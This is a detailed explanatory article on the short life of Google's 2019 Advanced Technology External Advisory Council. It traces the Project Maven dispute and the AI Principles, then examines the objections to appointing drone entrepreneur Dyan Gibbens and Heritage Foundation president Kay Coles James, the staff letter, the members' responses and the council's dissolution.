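# Dyan Gibbens, Kay Coles James and the collapse of Google's AI advisory council in 2019

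## Why Google created the council and how it was meant to work

On 26 March 2019 Google named eight outsiders to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC) to advise it on the ethics of its work in artificial intelligence. Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had met. Critics had objected most to the appointments of Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, who ran a Houston drone company that worked in energy and defence.

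The objection to Gibbens is hard to understand without knowing about the dispute over a Pentagon contract that had divided Google the year before. The dispute also led to the rules that the council was meant to help Google apply.

### Project Maven

Project Maven used AI to analyse drone video for the US Defense Department, which had huge amounts of data to sift. In 2017 Colonel Drew Cukor of the Marine Corps hoped that software would let one analyst do two or even three times as much work, according to Vanian (2018), in *Defense Department Is Using Google’s AI Tech to Help With Drone Surveillance*.

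Google signed its contract in September 2017. By Google's account, the Pentagon was simply using TensorFlow, the company's free software for building machine-learning systems, to pick out objects such as trucks in unclassified images. A Google spokesperson told Vanian that the technology flagged images for human review and was "for non-offensive uses only". Cukor had described the aim differently, saying that people and computers together would "increase the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Both descriptions can be true of the same software, and much of the argument inside Google seems to have been about which mattered more.

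The size of the deal was also in dispute. Google worked through ECS Federal, a contractor in Virginia. Google executives said the deal was worth only $9 million, but The Intercept (2018) reported that Google expected the work to grow to $250 million a year.

Many employees first heard of the project in late February 2018. An engineer, Liz Fong-Jones, drew attention to it on an internal blog, and many of her colleagues feared that the military would use the technology to choose people to kill, according to an account on the website of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI. By May, nearly 4,000 employees had signed a petition and about a dozen were resigning, Gizmodo (2018) reported. The petition's signatories wanted Google to cancel the contract immediately and adopt a policy against future military work. Some of those who left thought that humans should classify drone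 images, since lives could depend on it. Others complained that executives had stopped listening. Google could reply that TensorFlow is open source, so the Pentagon could keep using it with or without the contract.

By 1 June more than 4,000 people had signed the petition, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). That day Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek another. This was less than the petitioners had asked for, because Google would still finish the job. A week later Greene wrote in *Incorporating Google’s AI Principles into Google Cloud* (2018) that Google Cloud "honors its contracts". Google announced the council in the contract's last month.

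### The AI Principles of June 2018

Google published its *AI Principles* on 7 June 2018, six days after Greene spoke to her staff. They set out seven objectives, including social benefit, avoiding unfair bias and accountability to people, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. One was weapons and anything else built or used mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people". Another was surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

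The promise still allowed some military work. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote that the company would "continue our work with governments and the military in many other areas". AFP's *Google won't use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2018) reports that these included cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue.

The petitioners had asked Google to stay out of military work, but Pichai promised only to stay out of weapons. His rule depends on what a technology is for and hardly at all on who buys it. It might not even have excluded Maven. Greene wrote that Google would carry out the rest of the contract in a way "consistent with our AI principles", so she can hardly have thought that the principles forbade the work. The later dispute over Gibbens centred on this difference between avoiding weapons and avoiding military work. Someone who read the Principles literally could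 see nothing wrong with asking advice from the head of a company that sold drone services to the defence sector, but an employee who had signed the petition could see the same invitation as a step back toward the work that Google had just agreed to give up.

Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the Principles, as CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out. Google gave a partial answer six months later, when it described three internal groups that reviewed new projects, products and deals. A responsible innovation team did the daily work and first assessments. A group of senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, provided specialist knowledge, and a council of senior executives handled the hardest cases.

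These groups had conducted more than 100 reviews by then. Most of the cases fitted the Principles, and Google modified a few. It also decided to hold off on a general-purpose facial recognition API, which would have let outside developers build face recognition into their own products, until it had worked through "important technology and policy questions". In the same update, Google promised an external advisory group of experts from a variety of disciplines, which became ATEAC.

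### Mandate and powers

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, announced the council at EmTech Digital, a San Francisco conference run by MIT Technology Review. In *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), he said the council would consider "some of Google's most complex challenges" under the Principles, such as facial recognition and fairness in machine learning.

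Walker did not mention Maven, but journalists made the connection. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* presented the council as a way to avoid a second Maven. According to Piper (2019), in *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry*, the council's subjects included whether Google should work on military applications of AI. Walker's announcement does not list that subject, but if Piper is right, Gibbens would have advised on the question that had set off the 2018 protests.

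The members would serve for 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a report summarising their discussions, by the end of the year according to The Japan Times (2019). MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* instead described reports by the council itself, with feedback on Google's AI projects. Such reports would have given the council more influence than a company summary, but Walker's wording supports only the summary. The members would have been unpaid, according to Piper, whose later criticism is quoted in AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*.

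Walker also wrote that members spoke for themselves and not for their institutions. But his entry on James described the aims of her institution, the Heritage Foundation, and his entry on Gibbens described her company's line of business, which gave readers little reason to separate the two women from their institutions.

The council had no veto. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath and one of the eight members, wrote in *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* that Google never meant it to have executive control over the company. Internal groups remained responsible for overseeing and implementing the Principles, and the council was to complement them with "diverse perspectives", in Walker's phrase. Some of the first press reports overstated its role. The Register's *Google plonks right-wing think tanker and defence drone mogul on AI ethics* (2019) said Google had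 created the council to "oversee and implement" the Principles.

Bryson also disliked the name "ethics board", which much of the press had adopted. She wrote that this was an advisory council on advanced technology, and there was no reason for every member to know about ethics. A drone engineer is a less odd choice for a panel meant to tell Google about fields it does not know than for a panel of ethicists.

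In 2014 Google had appointed a similar council to advise it on the "right to be forgotten", the European court ruling under which people can ask a search engine to remove certain links about them. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement at the time, the council's ten members included Luciano Floridi, an Oxford philosopher who would later join ATEAC, and two Google executives, chairman Eric Schmidt and chief legal officer David Drummond. ATEAC had no Google executives.

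In a more recent and less encouraging precedent, Alphabet had disbanded the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind Health, the medical arm of its London AI laboratory, as it moved that arm into Google. The Register noted the day after the council's launch that the panel had urged DeepMind to clarify its relationship with Google shortly before Alphabet disbanded it.

### The first meeting

Walker said on stage that Google wanted to sit down with the council and "see what agenda they want to set", but at least one item was already on the agenda. At their first meeting, the members were to "stress test" a facial recognition policy that Google had drafted internally. This would take a whole day, which Bryson estimated was at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them.

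The people she talked to at Google seemed to her deeply disturbed by what the technology could do. She had wanted to ask them whether the draft covered only faces. Software can also learn about a person from posture, the sound of speech and laughter, the way someone uses a pen on a tablet, and written text, so a policy limited to faces would have missed these.

The draft may have come from Google's earlier decision to hold back the facial recognition API, though Bryson does not connect the two. Her description is good evidence that Google meant the council to do real work, but it does not show what Google would have done with the advice.

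### The eight members and how Google chose them

Five of the eight members were academics. Alessandro Acquisti of Carnegie Mellon University studied the economics of privacy, and Bubacarr Bah of the African Institute for Mathematical Sciences in South Africa was an applied mathematician. De Kai of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology worked on language processing and machine learning, Bryson on psychology and AI, and Floridi on digital ethics. William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state, led the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign policy think tank. James had experience in public policy, and Gibbens in industrial engineering and unmanned systems.

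Like Gibbens, Bryson had dealt with military technology. She was a consultant to the Red Cross on autonomous weapons and to Chatham House, a London think tank, on AI and the nuclear threat, according to the longer biographies that Google (2019) issued with the announcement.

Google published no criteria for choosing the council's members. Irina Raicu, who directs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, complained about this in MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*, and thought that more context might have changed the discussion that followed. The criteria we do have come from Bryson, a council member. By her account, Google looked for people who knew about things that it did not know or do in-house. It wanted diversity across broad spectrums, although no member was to represent a particular class of people. It also wanted members who were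 extremely likely to be forceful and critical, and who would say exactly what they thought whatever the implications, but who could also sit at a table, listen, and change their positions when they learned something new.

This list calls for some caution. Bryson wrote it after the council had ended (the Petrie-Flom Center (2019) at Harvard published her post on 9 April), and she had publicly defended her decision to stay on. She also seems to have heard at least part of it in a conversation she held after the council ended, to find out whether its end was really a loss. The reasons people give after a failure tend to be neater than the ones they acted on. But Bryson was also willing to criticize Google. She told the Telegraph that she did not understand the lack of transparency over the board, according to Adams in *Google Terminates AI Ethics Council After One Week*.

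Bryson's emphasis was different on the day of the launch. Google's people "say they need diversity in order to be convincing to society broadly", she wrote on Twitter, in a post that The Register reproduced, and she gave the Republican Party as an example of an audience to convince. A company may want varied advisers so that it can learn from them or so that their presence will persuade others, and Google could well have wanted both. But the second aim comes close to asking a member to represent a constituency, which Bryson later said Google had ruled out.

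The members had little chance to vet one another. Floridi had not known in advance who the other panellists would be, according to The Register's *Back to drawing board as Google cans AI ethics council* (2019). Bryson recalled an email that "finally revealed" the names, and admitted that she had been busy and had put off looking them up. She contacted the members she did not know, or asked people in their sectors about them, only when the criticism started on social media.

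The two recollections need not conflict. Bryson gives no date for the email, and Google could have sent it after the members had accepted but before it announced the council. Floridi would then have agreed to serve without knowing who the other members were. If so, Google gave up an early chance to hear from its advisers how outsiders would react to James and Gibbens.

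## Dyan Gibbens's appointment and the objections to it

Gibbens had spent about eight years on Air Force programmes, first in uniform and then as a consultant. Google described her company, Trumbull Unmanned, as working "in energy and defense", but the company mostly inspected equipment for oil companies. Much of the 2019 coverage blurred the distinction between her past Air Force work and her company's business, and the case against her looks different when they are considered separately.

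### From cruise missiles to oil fields

The fullest account of Gibbens's career is Keller's profile, *As An Entrepreneur, She's Still Jumping From Planes*. The Forbes content studio produced it under contract with the US military's advertising office, so it is flattering, but its dates and job titles fit the shorter biographies.

Gibbens graduated from the US Air Force Academy in 2004 with a degree in civil engineering. She then became an acquisitions officer, helping to get the Air Force the equipment it needs. At Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma City, she managed a team of ten and a $250 million portfolio that included the AGM-129A, a nuclear-armed cruise missile. She left active duty in 2009 as a captain, and old parachuting injuries kept her out of the reserve.

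After a year off, she returned to the Air Force as a consultant. From 2010 to 2013 she helped supply and maintain aircraft such as the RQ-4 Global Hawk, a large, unarmed drone used for surveillance and relaying communications. According to the biography Google issued, she also managed engineering and logistics for Air Force One, the president's plane. Nothing in these accounts suggests that she operated armed drones or helped choose targets.

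Google's biography of Gibbens left out her work on nuclear missiles, which was her closest connection to weapons. That work appears in an earlier version of the same text, Team Digitale's *Dyan Gibbens*, a page by the Italian government's digital office. The page introduced her as a speaker at the I7, a meeting on AI and the future of work held alongside the G7 in 2017. It says she earned her MBA while "managing stealth nuclear cruise missiles, a type of unmanned aircraft", whereas Google's version says she earned it while serving as "an Acquisitions Officer and engineer". The Italian page also describes Trumbull as flying drones for the energy sector alone, while Google's describes it as working in energy and defence.

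It is unclear whether Gibbens or Google removed the mention of missiles and added the mention of the defence business between the two versions. The edit hurt her in the dispute that followed because it drew attention to defence work that, on the evidence below, was a small part of Trumbull's work.

### What Trumbull did by 2019

Gibbens founded the company in 2013 with her husband Jeffrey, a former F-16 pilot. According to Keller, the idea came from Gibbens's doctoral studies, when she worked on a project to detect hydrocarbons from the air. A drone could inspect the top of a smokestack without anyone climbing it, and could replace some crewed flights.

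Trumbull's early business was in oil and gas. *Meet the women shaping the future of the drone business* (McCue, 2015) described a team of ten that mapped, monitored and inspected energy infrastructure for four of the world's largest oil companies, which Gibbens could not name because of non-disclosure agreements. She later told InnovationMap, in *Houston drone company has big business on the horizon*, that her first client was ExxonMobil and her second was Chevron. By the time of Keller's profile, which dates from about 2019 judging by Gibbens's stated age, Trumbull had 20 full-time and part-time employees, all but two of them veterans.

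Some of Trumbull's work was technically close to Project Maven. The company was developing computer vision, including deep learning, to find anomalies in drone images so that oil and gas companies could prevent large accidents.

Trumbull had wanted defence customers for years. *Government and Defense*, a page on its website from about 2015, offered "Tier-1 support to all levels of Defense and government organizations". It listed the team's experience with several military drones, including the MQ-1 and MQ-9, which can carry missiles. The team had gained this experience in previous jobs, however, and the page named no defence contract. McCue noted in the same year that Gibbens still held a top-secret clearance, which would have helped the company win one.

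It is hard to establish how much defence work Trumbull had won by March 2019. In the undated InnovationMap interview, Gibbens said that the company was doing more in energy "and now in the government", which suggests that government work was fairly new. "Government" can also include civilian agencies. The only defence awards with available figures came after Google dissolved the council. Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award*, a commercial copy of federal data on research grants and contracts for small businesses, lists a $49,965 Air Force award to Trumbull that began four months later, on 2 August 2019. A second award, for $1,499,100, followed in June 2020.

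The first award paid for a feasibility study. Air Force crews who operate surveillance sensors needed practice, but the aircraft they would work with in the field were rarely available at home. Trumbull proposed to substitute a small, hand-launched drone that would send encrypted video to the crew's aircraft. The second award covered both training and a "rapidly deployable combat support system" that would collect data on threats during operations.

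By 2020, Trumbull was doing military drone work of a kind that many of the Maven petitioners would have opposed. This does not show that it was doing such work when Google chose Gibbens. The awards do not rule it out either, because this type of data does not cover ordinary contracts and subcontracts, from which a small company can also earn money.

It is also unclear how much of Trumbull's revenue came from defence. Gibbens told Keller that she hoped to bring in $25 million the following year, and the Air Force money would have been minor compared with that. But Inknowvation's company profile *Trumbull Unmanned LLC*, last edited in 2023, puts revenue at less than half a million dollars. If that figure is closer to the truth, the second award would have changed the company's business considerably.

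The 2019 press descriptions vary in how well they match this record. Bloomberg's *Google AI Ethics Council Is Falling Apart After a Week* correctly stated that Gibbens and her co-founders "previously worked on U.S. military drones", which describes the founders' past work, not the company's. MIT Technology Review called Trumbull a company that "develops autonomous systems for the defense industry". This is much harder to support, because Trumbull mainly sold inspections and data, and the description omits its oil and gas work. The magazine may have shortened Google's phrase "energy and defense" to the more newsworthy half. The Register's headline called Gibbens a "defence drone mogul", which was an exaggeration given that she had about 20 employees.

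### Who asked Google to remove her

The evidence for a campaign against Gibbens is thin. Bloomberg reported on 1 April 2019 that "some AI experts and activists" had called on Google to remove her, but it didn't name or quote any of them. Galang (2019), in *Google's brand new AI ethics council is already falling apart*, wrote that "some AI researchers" wanted her gone, but only summarized the Bloomberg story.

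Piper reported in Vox's *Google's brand-new AI ethics board is already falling apart* (2019) that both James and Gibbens were "the subject of petitions calling for their removal". She described the petition against James, which she said thousands of Google employees had signed, but gave no organiser or number of signatures for one against Gibbens. Android Authority's *Google's week-old AI ethics group is already a hot mess* covered the story and noted that Vox had given no source for the calls to remove Gibbens.

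No text of a petition against Gibbens has come to light. The staff letter of 1 April asked Google to remove only James. AFP's *Google workers want ultra-conservative off AI council* (2019) and the Associated Press report *Real or artificial?* (O'Brien and Lerman, 2019) described the demand in the same way. The Associated Press report also covered the staff's success against the Pentagon drone contract, which would have been a natural place to mention a demand about a drone executive if the reporters had known of one.

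Piper may have seen a small petition that has since disappeared, but it seems more likely that she used "petitions" loosely to mean the calls that Bloomberg had reported. Bloomberg counted just over 500 signatures against James on the Monday morning and Piper counted thousands, so she was probably writing later and could have read the Bloomberg story. This is a guess, and it can't be settled without the petition itself.

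Other reports of anger at Gibbens are based on very little evidence. Common Dreams (2019) wrote that James was not the only member to provoke "intense criticism", citing a line from Vox that including Gibbens had "reopened old divisions in the company". MIT Technology Review called her a contentious choice because thousands of employees had protested against Maven. Those protests are a reason to expect objections to her, but the employee the magazine interviewed spoke about James, and the internal messages it described were also about James. Bryson's remark on Twitter that she knew "worse" about another member is not evidence against Gibbens, because Bryson named nobody.

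Bloomberg's report that some people outside Google wanted Gibbens removed is credible. Some employees very probably disliked her appointment too, given how many had signed the petition against Maven. But there is no sign of an organised staff campaign against her, and MIT Technology Review wrote at the time that "the greatest outrage" was over James.

### The argument over her seat

Since no critic's full statement against Gibbens survives, the objection has to be pieced together from the press reports. It goes roughly like this:

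1. Google's staff had rejected work on military drones.
2. Gibbens came from that field.
3. Her seat on the council therefore signalled that Google meant to return to such work, or gave a role to someone with an interest in its doing so.

The Maven petition supports the claim about the staff, at least for the thousands who signed it. *Google employees petition against Project Maven* (sUAS News, 2018) reproduces its text. The petition begins with the belief that "Google should not be in the business of war" and asks for a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". A defender of the appointment can answer that the AI Principles ruled out only weapons, so Gibbens's background was compatible with the company's stated policy.

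That answer would not have persuaded many critics, because they had objected to the policy too. Researchers outside Google had signed an open letter supporting the Maven petitioners. One of the first signatories posted it online as *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). When the Principles came out, the same signatory noted that Google would still work with the military.

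A better reply is based on the petition's wording, which was about what Google and its contractors would build, and an adviser doesn't build anything. Someone could want Google to refuse every military contract and still want it to hear from a person who had worked on military programmes, if only to understand what it was refusing.

The critics were right about the field Gibbens had worked in, and they could have made more of the fact that her past work involved nuclear missiles. Their objection was weaker if they meant her present business, which was mainly in energy. They also argued from her career alone. Neither Bloomberg nor MIT Technology Review quoted anything she had said about how the military should use AI or what Google should sell to it. A former acquisitions officer may favour such sales, but she may also know better than most people where they go wrong.

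People who reject the claim that Gibbens's seat signalled a return to military work usually argue that she had little power, as one of eight advisers without a veto. That answers the fear that she would push Google into defence contracts. It is a weaker answer to the claim about the signal, because a company can show its intentions through an appointment that carries no power. Google's announcement drew attention to the defence side of Trumbull without explaining why the company wanted her. Employees had to guess the reason, and after the events of the previous year, they had grounds to assume the worst.

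The charge of a conflict of interest concerns Trumbull, which was looking for defence customers and would arguably have gained if large technology companies had come to treat military drone work as normal. It might also have hoped to work with Google. But there is no evidence that the two companies did business together or planned to, and advice on Google's policies could have affected Trumbull's income only indirectly. Organisations usually deal with interests of this size by having members declare them and, if necessary, leave the room for certain discussions. The conflict would have been more serious if Trumbull had been a larger defence contractor or had been bidding alongside Google.

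Piper reported that the council would advise on military uses of AI, and the best argument for including Gibbens is that such a council needs somebody who knows how armed forces buy and use technology. Gibbens had managed military equipment from the buyer's side and had maintained a surveillance drone. Her graduate research covered computer vision and machine learning. She could probably have told the academics on the council what happens to a system like Maven's once the customer has it, and how far the customer can be held to a promise about its use.

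Her knowledge, though, was in procurement, maintenance and inspection, and none of her biographies mentions work on the law of war or on how commanders choose targets. She had started a foundation in 2018 that dealt with digital ethics, among other things, but this interest was recent compared with her engineering. Critics could fairly ask why Google had not chosen a retired officer or a military lawyer with nothing to sell. Part of the answer is that the council already had a member who knew the humanitarian side, since Bryson advised the Red Cross on autonomous weapons, and Gibbens would have added the view of someone who had worked inside the military.

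On balance, the objection was a better reason to ask Google for an explanation than to remove Gibbens. The worry about what her appointment signaled was reasonable, and Google could have addressed it by saying what it wanted from her and how it would handle her company's interests.

### Her response and later career

Gibbens does not appear to have replied in public to the calls for her removal. Trumbull's list of her talks includes Rice University in April 2019 and the Paris Airshow in June, but no event about Google or the council. She also did not distance herself from the appointment. A biography for Commercial UAV Expo, a drone trade show, still mentions that Google selected her as one of eight people "globally", without adding that the council never met. SXSW's *Dyan Gibbens*, a speaker page for the 2023 festival in Austin, does the same.

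Her work moved closer to the military after 2019. Since 2020 she has advised AFWERX and SpaceWERX, the innovation arms of the US Air Force and Space Force, which help the services find and fund commercial technology. AIAA's *Dyan Gibbens Strategic Advisor and Acting CTO AFWERX/SpaceWERX*, a biography in the programme for a 2023 aerospace conference, also lists her as acting chief technology officer. According to the biography, the White House's chief technology officer asked her in 2020 to join the Global Partnership on AI's working group on responsible AI, a role similar to the one she had lost at Google. She has also been a veteran fellow at Stanford's Hoover Institution and has served on the boards of Space Center Houston and the main American trade association for uncrewed vehicles.

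These roles came after Gibbens was appointed in 2019, so she could not have been judged on them then, even if they might seem to prove her critics right about her loyalties. They do suggest that her interest in defence was lasting and that Trumbull meant what it said on its 2015 sales page.

No official source confirms a report that Gibbens joined DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research. The nearest evidence is *Government*, a later page on the website of her company, Trumbull. It lists DARPA, NASA, the FBI and special operations forces among more than a dozen bodies that the company "has supported". The page gives no contracts or dates, and supporting an agency as a contractor is not the same as joining it.

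## The protest over Kay Coles James and the end of the council

The campaign against James is much better documented than the calls to remove Gibbens. Google employees published their case on 1 April 2019 and collected signatures until Google closed the council three days later. James answered them in the Washington Post the following week.

### What James and Heritage had said

James took over the Heritage Foundation around the end of 2017, after a career in government that included a post under George W. Bush. Her critics relied mainly on her recent Twitter posts about the Equality Act, a bill that congressional Democrats had introduced on 13 March. According to The Daily Signal's *5 Key Moments From Equality Act Hearing*, the bill would have added sexual orientation and gender identity to the characteristics protected under the 1964 Civil Rights Act.

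James called the bill "anything but equality" and wrote that it would "open every female bathroom and sports team to biological males", shut down businesses and charities, politicise medicine and endanger parental rights. The whole post appears in GLAAD's *Kay Coles James*, a profile by an LGBTQ advocacy group that is very critical of her. In another post, reported in The Verge's *Inside the Google employee backlash against the Heritage Foundation*, she objected that "powerful nations" were pushing "the radical redefining of sex".

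The Heritage Foundation made the same case at greater length. Its *Equality Act Would Create Inequality for Women* complained that "males who identify as females" were starting to dominate women's sports, and cited a high school sprinter who had lost medals to them. One Heritage article warned that the bill would "enable sexual assault", according to Gay City News' *Google Employees Slam Heritage Foundation Prez's New Role*.

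The employees who organised against James called her "vocally anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant". They could point to her own words for the first two labels, though she rejected them. The evidence for "anti-immigrant" is less direct. CNN's *Google employees demand removal of conservative member from AI-ethics council* (2019) and Kowitt's *Google Workers Want Heritage Foundation President with 'Anti-LGBTQ' Views Off A.I. Council* (2019) both described the posts that the organisers cited, but the only subject they mentioned was her opposition to bills such as the Equality Act. On immigration and climate, the press reported Heritage's positions, with MIT Technology Review writing that the foundation took a hard line on immigration and opposed regulating carbon emissions.

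A think tank exists to promote its positions, and James, as president of one, was partly responsible for them. Her defenders could have called the criticism guilt by association, since Google had said that members did not speak for their institutions. That defence is weaker for her than it would be for the professors on the council, because universities do not usually take positions on immigration.

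### The staff letter

The organisers called themselves Googlers Against Transphobia, and Gizmodo reproduced their letter in full. They mainly argued that the harms of AI "are not evenly distributed, and follow historical patterns of discrimination and ...". They said that some systems fail to recognise trans people, to "hear" more feminine voices or to "see" women of colour, while others profile immigrants, automate weapons or help the police to watch people. In their view, already marginalised people were therefore most at risk, and James opposed the interests of several of these groups. They argued that her seat worked against the council's purpose and that Google should have given the central place to "representatives from vulnerable communities". The organisers listed automated weapons among the harms but did not mention Gibbens.

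This argument depends on a step that the organisers did not defend, since someone can oppose the Equality Act and still want face recognition to work equally well on everyone. But the step is easier to accept given that the council's first meeting was to deal with facial recognition. MIT Technology Review noted that some AI systems had misidentified transgender people, and the members could hardly have discussed that problem for long without asking how software should classify a person's sex, a subject on which James had strong views.

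The organisers' second argument was against the appointment itself, whatever James might have said in meetings. They wrote that by appointing her, Google "elevates and endorses her views" and implies that those views are a valid perspective for a company to consider. They added that Google could not claim to support its trans employees while giving her the seat. A Google engineer who helped organise the letter told CNN they were "very disappointed" more than angry, having felt until then that the company "had the backs of trans employees".

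According to the letter, an unnamed person at Google who took credit for choosing James had defended the choice as a way to ensure "diversity of thought". The organisers called this defence a "weaponization of the language of diversity" but did not explain the phrase. They probably meant that companies had adopted the language of diversity to include people they had shut out, and that Google was now using it to bring in someone who opposed legal protection for some of those people. Liz Fong-Jones, the engineer who had drawn attention to Project Maven and had since left Google, made a similar complaint to Kowitt. She said employees had been asking the company to involve marginalised people in its discussions of AI, and that it had done the opposite.

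### The replies

The Verge reported that some employees defended the appointment on Google's internal message boards. Some thought James would bring more views into the discussion of AI, while others thought the council was probably "a political creation" and so needed a conservative. Their opponents dismissed this as pandering. The two defences are hard to reconcile, because the first depends on Google listening to James and the second would hold even if it ignored her.

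In *I Wanted to Help Google Make AI More Responsible*, James (2019) described the protest as an attack on her for being a conservative. She wrote that she had joined the council to offer a conservative perspective and to test her thinking on people who might disagree. The invitation had reassured her because Heritage relied on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience and was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative voices.

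James found it odd that employees had called her a bigot, since she was "a 69-year-old black woman who grew up fighting segregation". In 1961, at age 12, she was one of about two dozen black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. White pupils stuck her with pins and pushed her down the stairs. She wrote that the hostility at Google reminded her of that time, and that the company had given in to "a rage mob".

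James's history shows that she knew about discrimination, but it does not answer the letter's objections. She did not mention the Equality Act or transgender people, or discuss whether AI harms some groups more than others. She also took the objection to be about conservatism in general, although one of the letter's drafters had told MIT Technology Review that she was more than a conservative voice and was "a reactionary who denies trans people exist". This description goes further than the posts that critics cited, in which she opposed treating trans women as women in law and in sport.

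James was more persuasive when she wrote that the protest had denied her fellow members the chance to question her about what they might see as a contradiction between her policy views and her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". They might well have done so, because at least two of them had said they meant to argue with her. But a good discussion would not have satisfied the protest's organisers, who thought that giving her the seat was itself harmful.

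### From the announcement to the closure

Criticism of James began on Tuesday 26 March, the day Google announced the council. That day, one Twitter user asked what Google hoped to get from an adviser "who hates trans people, foreigners, and the environment", in a post that Packt Hub reproduced. Google employees called her appointment "horribly negligent or outright malicious", according to The Verge.

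On Saturday 30 March, Alessandro Acquisti announced on Twitter that he would not serve on the council. The organisers published their letter on Medium on the morning of Monday 1 April. They complained that Google had announced the council only days before the International Transgender Day of Visibility, which fell on 31 March.

The number of signatures grew quickly. Boing Boing's *Citing transphobic policies, 172+ googlers call for removal of Heritage Foundation* (2019) gave an early count of just over 170 employees. Bloomberg reported more than 500 by late Monday morning, and MIT Technology Review reported 855 employees and 143 other people by 5:30 that afternoon, Eastern time. The organisers reported more than 1,600 employees by the end of Tuesday. When Google closed the council on Thursday 4 April, the organisers thanked "over 2300 Googlers" and more than 300 outside supporters, while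 Gizmodo counted around 2,500 signatures. A later copy of Googlers Against Transphobia's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) lists 2,476 Googlers as its authors.

These figures are somewhat uncertain. Employees signed anonymously and the letter showed only their number, so outsiders had to trust the organisers' count. The organisers also told CNN that more than 900 employees had signed by midday on Monday, which is slightly more than the magazine found that afternoon. Perhaps they included names that they had not yet added to the page. Even allowing for this uncertainty, the letter drew more than half as many employees in less than four days as the Maven petition had drawn in about three months, though far fewer than the 20,000 who had walked out in late 2018 over Google's handling of sexual harassment.

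The outside supporters signed by name. They included researchers on bias in AI, such as Joy Buolamwini, the founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, and Safiya Noble of UCLA, and writers such as Naomi Klein and Rebecca Solnit. Common Dreams reported on the day the letter appeared that Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, had started its own petition in support of the employees.

Google made little effort to defend its choice in public. It did not respond when CNN, Kowitt, The Verge and Gay City News asked about James. After the council closed, Axios' *Google ends controversial AI advisory board* reported that a source had earlier told Axios the company planned to keep her because it wanted a range of voices and valued her free-market outlook. Either the source was wrong or Google changed its plans within days.

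### What the other members did

Acquisti gave almost no reason for leaving. He wrote that he was devoted to research on "fairness, rights & inclusion in AI" but did not believe the council was "the right forum" for him to do this work. He declined to say more to Kowitt or the Associated Press. The organisers wrote that he had resigned "in the wake of the controversy", which is accurate about the timing but could easily be read to mean that he left because of James. He may well have, but he did not say so. He was the only member to leave, although Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* referred to "high-profile resignations".

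In a Facebook post that Business Insider dates to Wednesday 3 April, Luciano Floridi called asking for James's advice "a grave error" and wrote that Google had "misjudged what it means to have representative views". He hoped that she would resign and had personally recommended that Google remove her. But he decided to stay on the council and "double" his efforts to support knowledge and tolerance there, since Google had asked for his advice as well as hers. He wrote that resigning might become the only solution if he made no difference, but he was not convinced that he should do it "before even trying", as The Register quoted him.

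He could consistently agree with the organisers about James and stay on the council, because they were asking Google to remove her, not asking the other members to leave. His presence risked helping to make the council respectable while she remained on it, but he seems to have accepted that risk for as long as he had a chance of being useful.

Joanna Bryson also stayed, but she was less sure that Google had made a mistake. In an interview for O'Brien and Lerman's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, she described herself as a liberal and said political diversity on the council made sense to her. She did not believe that the members were there for show: "I just don't think Google is that stupid." She told The Register that "bullying and shunning" were not solutions and that she would have tried to win James over in meetings. She wrote on Twitter that it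 was wrong to promote agendas of hate, but at least slightly possible that the appointment was the "least worst option" for having global influence.

After Google closed the council, Bryson turned her criticism on the company. She had been waiting to see whether it would stand by a difficult decision or correct it. People had told her that it would give up, but she hadn't believed them because she thought Google must have some process "for either communicating or improving decisions". She now admitted that those who had called her naive were right. Her complaint is fair whatever one thinks of James's appointment. Google could have published its reasons for choosing James if it had good ones, or otherwise removed her and kept the other members who were willing to serve.

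Bryson went further on her blog, writing that everyone, and especially the disadvantaged communities in whose name people had attacked the council, would be "less safe next month" than if it had met. The claim is hard to accept as it stands, because Google could have ignored the council's advice.

In August 2024 Bryson added a postscript about James, mostly a passage from Wikipedia. According to the passage, conservatives and allies of Donald Trump criticised Heritage under James's leadership, and her successor, Kevin Roberts, spoke of "institutionalizing Trumpism". Bryson drew no explicit conclusion, but she seems to have wanted readers to see James as more moderate than the people who replaced her. That may be so, but the protest was about James's views on transgender people, which the postscript does not mention.

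In *Raising AI*, De Kai (2025) recalled that fear had dominated the dispute on all sides. Google's employees feared for their diversity values, conservatives for their traditional ways of life, and LGBTQ people for their families and safety. He blamed social media algorithms for amplifying these fears, and he also blamed misinformation about the council. The BBC, for example, had described it as an independent oversight board. De Kai pointed out that the council had no power of oversight and that a group Google had set up was obviously not independent. Its job was to bring in voices from outside the company's "California culture bubble".

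De Kai was right about the council's powers, but misunderstanding them explains little of the anger. The organisers had correctly described the council as a body tasked with "informing the company's decisions", and they objected to James anyway. They had not been misled about her posts either. De Kai himself wrote that she "had just tweeted against transgender access to preferred restrooms".

The positions of Bubacarr Bah and William Burns are less clear. The Register asked the remaining members for comment after the closure, but its report doesn't quote Bah or Burns, and neither do the Bloomberg and Associated Press reports. They may have commented elsewhere.

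### Google's closing statement

Google announced the end of the council on 4 April in a short statement, which it also placed at the top of Walker's original post. The company wrote that it had become clear that "in the current environment, ATEAC can't function as we wanted". It was therefore "going back to the drawing board" and would find other ways to get outside opinions. When Business Insider asked about Bryson's criticism, a spokesman sent the same statement.

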